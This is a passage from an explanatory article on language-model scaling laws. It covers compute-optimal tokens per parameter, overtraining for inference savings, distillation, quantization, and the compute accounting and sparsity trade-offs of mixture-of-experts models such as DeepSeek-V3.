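Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run (the warmup) and lower it towards the end (the decay), which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every run. They took many of their measurements partway through a run, before the learning rate had dropped. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their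 length.

That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed the method one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets. Their starting point corresponds to an exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

| Method | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
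|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counts the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matches the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tunes the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Matching the decay to each run barely changed the exponent, and the final version agreed with Chinchilla without using any decay at all.

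The other three changes matter because the original choices distorted the results for small models most:

- The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Leaving it out misses about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models tested but about 90 percent in the smallest.
- The warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire best run for some small models. They needed extra data just to get past it.
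- Each training step used about half a million tokens, so the small models' best runs had only a few hundred steps.

Such errors shrink as models grow, so they made the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does. In the reproduction of Kaplan's method on RefinedWeb, the best ratio fell from about 1,500 tokens per parameter at the smallest compute budget to 8 at the largest. After the corrections, the ratio stayed between 14 and 16.

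*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two scaling laws to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings make up well under 1 percent of a model the size of GPT-3, but about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. Kaplan and colleagues studied models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

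Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate models in this size range and counted parameters as Kaplan did, leaving out the embeddings. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The two reconciliations disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting, but both found that the decay schedule matters little, and both recovered an exponent near 0.5 after fixing the problems with small models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis to test how much its result would change, and again confirmed Chinchilla's guidance. Kaplan's 0.73 was therefore probably wrong from the start, rather than made obsolete by better training methods.

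### Whether 20 tokens per parameter still holds

The finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate has held up better than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta ran experiments at up to 10²² FLOP to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), extrapolating the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

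This could mean that the best ratio rises with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had seen signs of this, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, and fitted a more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size. They concluded that 20 tokens per parameter is right only at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP and that the best ratio climbs steadily after that. They pointed out that recent Llama and Qwen models use much higher ratios, but this is weak evidence because developers also choose high ratios to save on inference.

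Other researchers have read the same runs differently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, kept Chinchilla's formula but raised the sum of its two shrinking terms to a power:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one, as it did in the Farseer runs. This can't happen under Chinchilla's formula. The new formula cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. Fitted to the Farseer runs, it implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. Two estimates that didn't assume any formula agreed. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, these methods give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla's formula, fitted to the same runs, gives about 380.

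Some of that fall may be an artifact, because Li and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts, as Kaplan and colleagues had. On Meta's own runs, Videau and colleagues found that the best ratio rises by nearly 20 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) found that the best size grows as the square root of compute in both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data, which would keep the ratio constant. The Farseer runs alone have therefore supported a rising, a falling and a constant ratio.

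Part of the problem is that some published experiments varied the number of training tokens per parameter too little to support predictions at larger scales. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found this in 13 of the 24 experiments it examined.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the text and the tokenizer. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compared models trained on programming code with 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOP each and found a significantly lower loss at 150 tokens per parameter than at 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best amount of data is nearly constant when measured in bytes of text per parameter, so a tokenizer that packs more text into each token lowers the best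 number of tokens per parameter.

For dense models trained on general text, 20 to 40 tokens per parameter is a reasonable range for forecasts, and the choice within it makes little difference to model size. At fixed compute, the best size is inversely proportional to the square root of this ratio. With 100 times GPT-3's compute, the best size is about 510 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and 360 billion at 40. The ratio of 150 found for code would give about 190 billion, which is still a smaller change than the tenfold drop from Kaplan's 5 trillion to 510 billion.

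## Overtraining: smaller models trained on more data

A ratio of 20 to 40 tokens per parameter gives roughly the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model. Every token served takes 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, so a developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more data. This is called *overtraining*. The term means only that the model is trained past the compute-optimal ratio, and an overtrained model normally keeps improving with more training.

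### The optimum with inference included

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a compute budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, did the reverse. They fixed the loss, as a stand-in for quality, and looked for the cheapest way to reach it over the model's lifetime. If users will eventually put S tokens through the model, counting both their requests and its answers, the developer should minimize

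6ND + 2NS

among all the pairs of N and D that give the required loss. A smaller model makes every token cheaper, in training and in use, while the extra data it needs adds only to the training cost.

No closed formula gives the best N, so Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically. The condition at the minimum is still simple. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + S/(3D)).

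If S is zero, this is the Chinchilla condition. The new term, S/(3D), is the model's inference compute divided by its training compute. When inference and training use equal compute, the bracket is 2, and the developer should shrink the model until a small percentage increase in parameters would lower the loss twice as much as the same percentage increase in data.

### Halving Chinchilla

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants for the scaling law, its finite size adds 0.0815 to the loss and its finite data adds 0.0752. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the contribution from size to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the contribution from data has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times the data, or 3.65 trillion tokens.

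The smaller model needs 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 30 percent more than the larger model's 5.9 × 10²³. It saves 70 billion FLOP on every token it serves, so it recovers the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues note that demand for popular models can exceed billions of tokens a day. At 10 billion a day, recovering the extra compute would take a little over eight months.

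| Parameters | Training tokens for the same loss | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Beats the 70-billion model after serving | Best size when serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – | Almost nothing |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion tokens | 9.4 trillion tokens |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion tokens | 360 trillion tokens |
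| Under 10.7 billion | Impossible | – | – | – | – |

Halving Chinchilla's size while keeping the same loss takes little extra training compute, but halving it again takes far more. Under this formula, a model with fewer than 10.7 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of data, because its size alone adds more to the loss than Chinchilla's size and data do together.

Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save 17 percent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model instead. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which saves 28 percent. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants. With the corrected constants, under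 which extra data helps more, the best model in the second example has about 12 billion parameters and saves about 43 percent.

All of this assumes that the developer can predict demand before training starts. For any given model, lifetime compute rises linearly with S, so a developer who only wants to minimize expected compute can choose a model based on the expected number of tokens. However, overestimating and underestimating demand can waste different amounts of compute. Choosing the 35-billion-parameter model over the 70-billion-parameter one wastes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP if nobody uses it, while choosing the larger model wastes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP if users put 9.4 trillion tokens through it.

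### Tokens per parameter on record

Developers of open models publish enough to show how far they moved toward smaller models trained on more data. The table covers only dense models. It draws on Epoch AI's table of open-weight models and the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page that collects figures from developers' reports.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
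|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 379 billion | 2 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
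| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 519 |
| Qwen3-32B | May 2025 | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | May 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 188 |

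The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are the clearest case. Between July 2023 and April 2024, Meta increased the training data 7.5-fold and kept the model size the same. Training compute rose 7.5-fold by the 6ND rule and about tenfold by Epoch AI's estimates. A forecaster who projected size from compute at a constant 20 tokens per parameter would have expected a model about three times larger.

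Llama 3.1 405B is an exception. Meta chose its size to be approximately compute-optimal, but trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that those smaller models outperform compute-optimal models with the same inference budget. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B is another large model with a ratio of training tokens to parameters close to Chinchilla's.

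The most extreme ratios of tokens to parameters exaggerate how much compute developers were willing to use for overtraining. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the same 36 trillion tokens, so the smallest has the highest ratio simply because it has the fewest parameters. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2 percent of the compute used to train Qwen3-32B.

Across open-weight models, the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by August 2025 recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. This increase uses up most of the growth in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, models would become 2.2 times larger each year at a constant ratio, but only about 1.3 times larger if the ratio also grows 3.1-fold. The comparison is rough because the fivefold figure describes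 the leading models, many of which are closed.

Overtraining can change a forecast of model size as much as replacing Kaplan's exponent with Chinchilla's. With 100 times GPT-3's compute, a model trained on 400 tokens per parameter would have about 114 billion parameters, compared with 510 billion at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Demand and the cost of serving it

Erdil attributes much of the shrinkage to the jump in use after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Until then, developers had mostly tried to minimize training compute for a given level of ability. Afterwards, demand was far higher than providers had probably expected, and the cost of running models began to matter more.

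The timing mostly fits, but some developers had this idea earlier. Meta released its first LLaMA models in February 2023, and Sardana and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers already gave the lower inference cost of small models as a motive. Meta probably planned those models before anyone could see how popular ChatGPT would be.

There is little direct evidence on usage. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on media coverage, that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than for serving users or final training runs. This does not make inference less important in choosing a model's size, because the best size depends on the model's inference compute relative to its own training run, and both can be small compared with the experiments.

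OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as a sign that further scaling may not always bring proportionate economic value.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation is training a small model to match an existing larger one. In the simplest version, the large model generates text and the developer trains the small model on it. Other versions use the large model's internal numbers, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the single token that came next.

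A developer can use a large model to help train a small one, making the small model better than its size and data would suggest. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve its smaller models in post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. After post-training, Llama 3 8B scored 69.4 percent on MMLU. Chinchilla had scored 67.6 percent with almost nine times the parameters and slightly less training compute. The formula predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters can't reach Chinchilla's loss however many tokens it is trained on, so extra training tokens were probably only part of the reason for the higher score. Meta also had better data, and MMLU scores don't depend on loss alone.

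The evidence is weaker for closed models. Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic likely distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, but this is a guess. If it is right, the sizes of released models understate what those companies were training at the time, because distillation requires training a larger model first.

Developers can also spend more compute without enlarging the model by training it on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, and an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train on it. Writing the token therefore takes about 17 times as much compute as training on it, and more if the developer discards most of the output. Erdil argues that a company can use synthetic data to put far more compute into each token while keeping the Chinchilla ratio and the model's size the same.

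Synthetic data is common. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists 5.5 trillion synthetic or rewritten tokens out of 10 trillion for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi-4, and more than 8 trillion out of 17 trillion for Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee. Meta used no synthetic data in the main training of Llama 3.1 405B.

It is less clear that generating this data took much of anyone's compute. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia rephrased web text with a Qwen model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token. At that size, generating a token takes less compute than training on it. Heavy use of synthetic data also doesn't always go with a small model, since Trinity Large has 400 billion total parameters. Of the causes Erdil lists, this one has the least evidence.

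### Reasoning and repeated sampling

Since 2024 developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A reasoning model can generate orders of magnitude more tokens than an ordinary one on the same benchmark, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). These tokens count towards S. If each answer takes ten times as many tokens, the halved Chinchilla makes up for its extra training compute after a tenth as many answers.

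Speed matters more too. A chatbot used to be fast enough if it generated text as quickly as people read, but users will notice a slow model when they have to wait for ten hidden tokens per visible one. Faster generation also allows more reasoning in the same time, and *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that a small model with well-allocated reasoning can beat a larger one on difficult problems. The gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

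Sardana and colleagues' calculation counts the compute used for every served token. With reasoning, extra tokens also improve the answer, so the best model size depends on how much compute a developer plans to use on each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect for the simplest method, in which a model attempts the same problem k times and succeeds if any attempt is right. The paper fixes separate compute budgets for training and inference. Since each attempt by a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token, an inference budget C allows k = C/(2N) attempts, and a model half the size gets twice as many. The paper adds a term for the number of attempts, G/k^γ, to Chinchilla's loss formula, where G and γ are fitted constants. For a fixed inference budget, this term grows with N because a bigger model gets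 fewer attempts. This lowers the best model size even before accounting for how many people will use the model.

They fitted this formula, and another that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Both formulas predicted that training far past 20 tokens per parameter would be optimal. Roberts and colleagues then compared models with equal training compute and equal inference budgets. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter, solved 57.9 percent when given 27 attempts. The best Chinchilla-style model, with 901 million parameters, solved 18.4 percent with one attempt. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, and again after fine-tuning on the three tasks tested, though fine-tuning somewhat reduced the predicted optimal amount of overtraining.

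Small models probably have less of an advantage in real products than this result suggests. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when there is a way to pick out the right attempt. Picking it out is easy for code with tests and hard for most questions. The models were also all tiny, and on one set of science questions the better model succeeded 0.14 percent of the time and the other 0.07 percent. The result also may not apply to a single long chain of reasoning, which is different from many short independent attempts.

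Reasoning doesn't seem to favor small models when only training costs are counted. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how to divide a budget between pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text, or here on human games) and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results to estimate the best split. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for one with 680 million. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla ratio. The two studies are compatible, because reasoning favors small models mainly by making it important that they are cheaper to use, and this budget left out the cost of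 serving users.

The shift toward smaller models also has a limit. Erdil expects the larger of two models to do better as the inference budget grows, because the smaller one may lose coherence over long texts or miss patterns that hard problems require. Small models would then be better suited to reasoning that uses little compute than to very long reasoning on hard problems, where large models would do better.

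### What overtraining costs

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, to check whether small models keep learning at extreme ratios. The loss kept falling, although only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, about the range Hoffmann and colleagues used, overestimated the benefit of extra data at higher ratios. The estimate for the 35-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla is just outside that range and probably about right, but the one for 17.5 billion parameters, at 1,680 tokens per parameter, is likely too optimistic.

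Long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent on a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a version trained on half as much data.

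Their explanation is that longer training makes the parameters more sensitive to change. When they added random noise to the parameters of small models, the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At some point the growing damage outweighs the improvement from longer training. Fine-tuning, which also changes the parameters, showed the same pattern.

The problem appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter. Llama 3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, well below either figure, so the problem probably matters for the smallest models but does little to explain the sizes of the largest ones.

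Developers may also be able to avoid much of catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining makes a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attributed the problem to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which makes the loss rise sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that 1-billion-parameter models performed better after fine-tuning when pretraining used a stronger penalty on large parameters.

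A similar dispute concerns quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Developers use it, like overtraining, to make models cheaper to run, but *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) found that the two interfere with each other. In more than 465 training runs, the loss added by quantization grew roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter, and exponentially as the number of bits fell. Past a certain point, more training data made the quantized model worse. The largest models tested had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 26 billion tokens.

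Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute the growth in quantization error to the learning rate as well. They examined six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, quantization error barely changed over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers lowered it. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model on 10 to 100 billion tokens and found similar errors at every training length once the learning rate had dropped. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a different schedule, the error grew more slowly with data or not at all. Their evidence is stronger than Kumar and colleagues' for models of practical size, and it suggests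 that a developer can overtrain a model and still store it at low precision if the learning-rate schedule suits both.

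## Mixture-of-experts models: total and active parameters

Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model without making it smaller, by using a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active ones, so its sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters, is 18x.

### One layer, step by step

Each layer of a language model applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers have this design. Each of these layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight.

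A token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers, u, and goes through four steps:

1. The router, a small matrix, holds a list of 7,168 numbers for each routed expert. It multiplies the token's list by the expert's list entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score s between 0 and 1.
2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, with the restriction that they sit on at most four servers.
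3. These eight experts and the shared expert each turn the token's list into a new list of the same length.
4. The layer divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g that add up to 1. It multiplies each routed expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the shared expert's output and the original list.

As a formula, the layer's output is

u + F_shared(u) + Σ gᵢFᵢ(u), where gᵢ = sᵢ/Σsⱼ

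and both sums run over the eight selected experts.

Without some correction, a few experts can end up with most of the tokens. They then get most of the training, which makes the router pick them even more often, while the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. The training loss for earlier models included a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustment that the router adds to that expert's score. After every training step, the adjustment fell by 0.001 if the expert had received too many tokens and rose by 0.001 if it had received too few. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, and the weights on their outputs still come from the original scores. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

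### Counting DeepSeek-V3's parameters and compute

Each expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 matrices, or 44 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts hold about 656 billion parameters, 98 percent of the model. A token uses nine experts per layer (3.5 percent), which together have 23 billion parameters. Another 14 billion or so, mostly in attention, are used for every token, bringing the active count to 37 billion, or 5.5 percent of the model's parameters.

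DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Estimating DeepSeek-V3's training compute from its total parameters instead of its active parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. DeepSeek-V3 would then seem to have taken more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, when it actually took about a twelfth as much.

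The reported chip time confirms that training compute should be calculated from active parameters. DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, so the estimate based on active parameters implies about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. The estimate based on total parameters implies 6.2 × 10¹⁵, about three times the chip's maximum even at the low precision DeepSeek used.

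### What sparsity costs

DeepSeek-V3 needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters, but it has 18 times as many parameters to store. At one byte per parameter, it needs at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while the dense model would fit on one.

DeepSeek uses many more chips than that, with 320 in its smallest installation for generating text. Each chip holds one expert from every mixture-of-experts layer. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory no matter how few tokens the expert receives, and each token goes to only 1 in 32 of the routed experts. For the average expert to receive 256 tokens at a time, the installation has to process about 8,200 tokens at once. Sparse models therefore gain more than dense ones from serving many users together.

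The chips also have to communicate more, because in every mixture-of-experts layer they send each token's numbers to the chips that hold its experts and then send the results back. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that most designs need two of these transfers in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In DeepSeek's training, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek hid most of the delay by having the chips compute on one part of a batch while they exchanged data for another, but the communication occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processing units.

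Training is also harder to tune because each expert sees only a fraction of the data. DeepSeek's batches grew to about 63 million tokens, of which the average routed expert received 2 million. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) argues that training settings chosen at one level of sparsity may therefore not suit another. Researchers don't yet agree on how to adjust them. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) found that models with more experts need a lower learning rate. But *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that doubling the share of active experts lowered the best learning rate, which suggests that sparser models need a higher one.

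### From a few large experts to many small ones

Sparse language models are older than GPT-3. Ludziejewski and colleagues trace them to a 2017 model with 137 billion parameters. Google's GShard and Switch Transformer followed, and Switch sent each token to one expert per layer. Developers scaled these early models by trial and error rather than using scaling laws.

The first systematic results were discouraging. A 2022 study found that sparse models were more efficient than dense ones only up to a certain size. Another found that the benefit fell sharply beyond 256 experts, according to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). Later work attributed the size limit partly to the 2022 study training every model on the same number of tokens and keeping the experts at a fixed size.

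Developers then made the experts smaller and more numerous. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses four of 128 experts, and Kimi K2, which uses eight of 384. Kimi K3 has 896 experts. Sparsity also rose, from about 4x in xAI's Grok-1 in 2023 to 18x in DeepSeek-V3 and 32x in Kimi K2. Among the 2026 models listed earlier, those with disclosed active parameter counts range from 19x to 33x.

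### Scaling laws with sparsity

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with up to 98 percent of the experts inactive. They fitted the formula

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e,

where N is total parameters and S is the share of experts that a token doesn't use. The first two terms and the constant e have the same form as Chinchilla's formula. The third depends on sparsity alone and, because the fitted λ is negative, shrinks as sparsity rises. The fourth is roughly a power law in active parameters, since (1−S)N approximates the active count and the fitted δ and γ are almost equal.

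At every compute budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best active size fell, which left more compute for training tokens. When total size was fixed, too much sparsity raised the loss because too few parameters remained active. Models with up to about 500 million parameters did best with no sparsity at most budgets. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, also found that the best share of active parameters falls as total size grows.

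Ludziejewski and colleagues used a different formula, in which the number of experts changes both the constants and the exponents of Chinchilla's law. They fitted it to over 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters. In one test, sparse models beat a dense model with the same 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute, because having fewer active parameters let them train on more data. Sparsity can therefore help even when memory is scarce, though less so for large training runs. Under their formula, the best model for a single 80-gigabyte chip has 16 experts when trained with 10²² FLOP but is dense at 10²⁴, where the active parameters alone need most of the memory.

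In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how many times as much compute a dense model would need to match a sparse model's loss. They trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that this multiple grows as a smaller share of the experts is active and as training compute increases. Experts worked best when their width was about a sixth of the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. As a test, they trained a model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data with more than seven times the compute.

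If only arithmetic is counted, none of these formulas gives a best level of sparsity. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) confirmed this at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, using models of up to 79 billion total parameters. Loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range, at about 67x. They then accounted for memory and communication delays on an actual cluster. For a five-day run on four servers with Nvidia's B200 chips, models sparser than 25x could not finish their planned training in time, and the best design was less sparse than the best one based on arithmetic alone. Server memory also limits a model's total size, as the next section explains.

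### Does 8x sparsity save 3x the compute?

Some forecasters summarize Abnar and colleagues' charts as showing that 8x sparsity is worth about three times the training compute of a dense model, and 30x sparsity about six times. The optimal number of tokens per active parameter is supposed to rise by the same factors.

There is a simple reason to expect the two to rise together. Suppose a sparse model behaves like a dense model with m times its active parameters. With N now standing for active parameters, its loss is

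L = E + A/(mN)^α + B/D^β,

while training still costs 6ND. This is Chinchilla's formula for a model of size mN, so the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens for each of the mN parameters, or 20m tokens per active parameter. A dense model with the same loss would have m times as many active parameters and would take m times the compute to train on the same data.

The table gives the two quantities at 10²¹ FLOP, calculated from the published formulas. For Ludziejewski and colleagues, it uses the sizes they recommend for 8 and 32 experts, which correspond to slightly lower sparsity.

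| Source | Compute gain at 8x | Compute gain at 30x | Rise in best tokens per active parameter at 8x | Rise at 30x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' summary | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Abnar and colleagues | 5 | 13 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Tian and colleagues | 3.1 | 5.6 | – | – |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 3.8 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | – | – | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The forecasters' compute gains look about right, although Abnar and colleagues' formula gives much larger ones. That formula is least reliable at high sparsity. It explained 99 percent of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68 percent in the held-out runs at 98 percent sparsity. The results from Sarkar and colleagues are less reliable at low sparsity, because the trends they report start at 2x sparsity and the comparison with a dense model is an extrapolation.

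The evidence that the best token ratio rises by the same factors is weaker. Sarkar and colleagues' formula supports it, but Abnar and colleagues' formula gives a much smaller rise. Part of the gain in Abnar and colleagues' formula comes from a term that depends only on sparsity and lowers the loss without changing the best split between parameters and data. All the studies that estimate the best split find that it moves towards more data.

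It is also unclear how these numbers change at the scale of today's leading models. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that the gain from 30x sparsity grows from 5.6 at 10²¹ FLOP to 14 at 10²⁵. Abnar and colleagues saw no clear change over a much narrower range of compute. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants, not its exponents, in which case the gain wouldn't keep growing. The effect of adding experts on the best token ratio may even shrink as compute grows. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' results, going from a dense model to 32 experts raises that ratio 6.5-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP but only 2.4-fold at 10²².

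Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. In Abnar and colleagues' tests, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, possibly because they use less compute per token. Longer reasoning may make up for this. The one sparse model the researchers tested for this gained more accuracy from each extra word of reasoning than they expected from a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

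### Two ratios for one model

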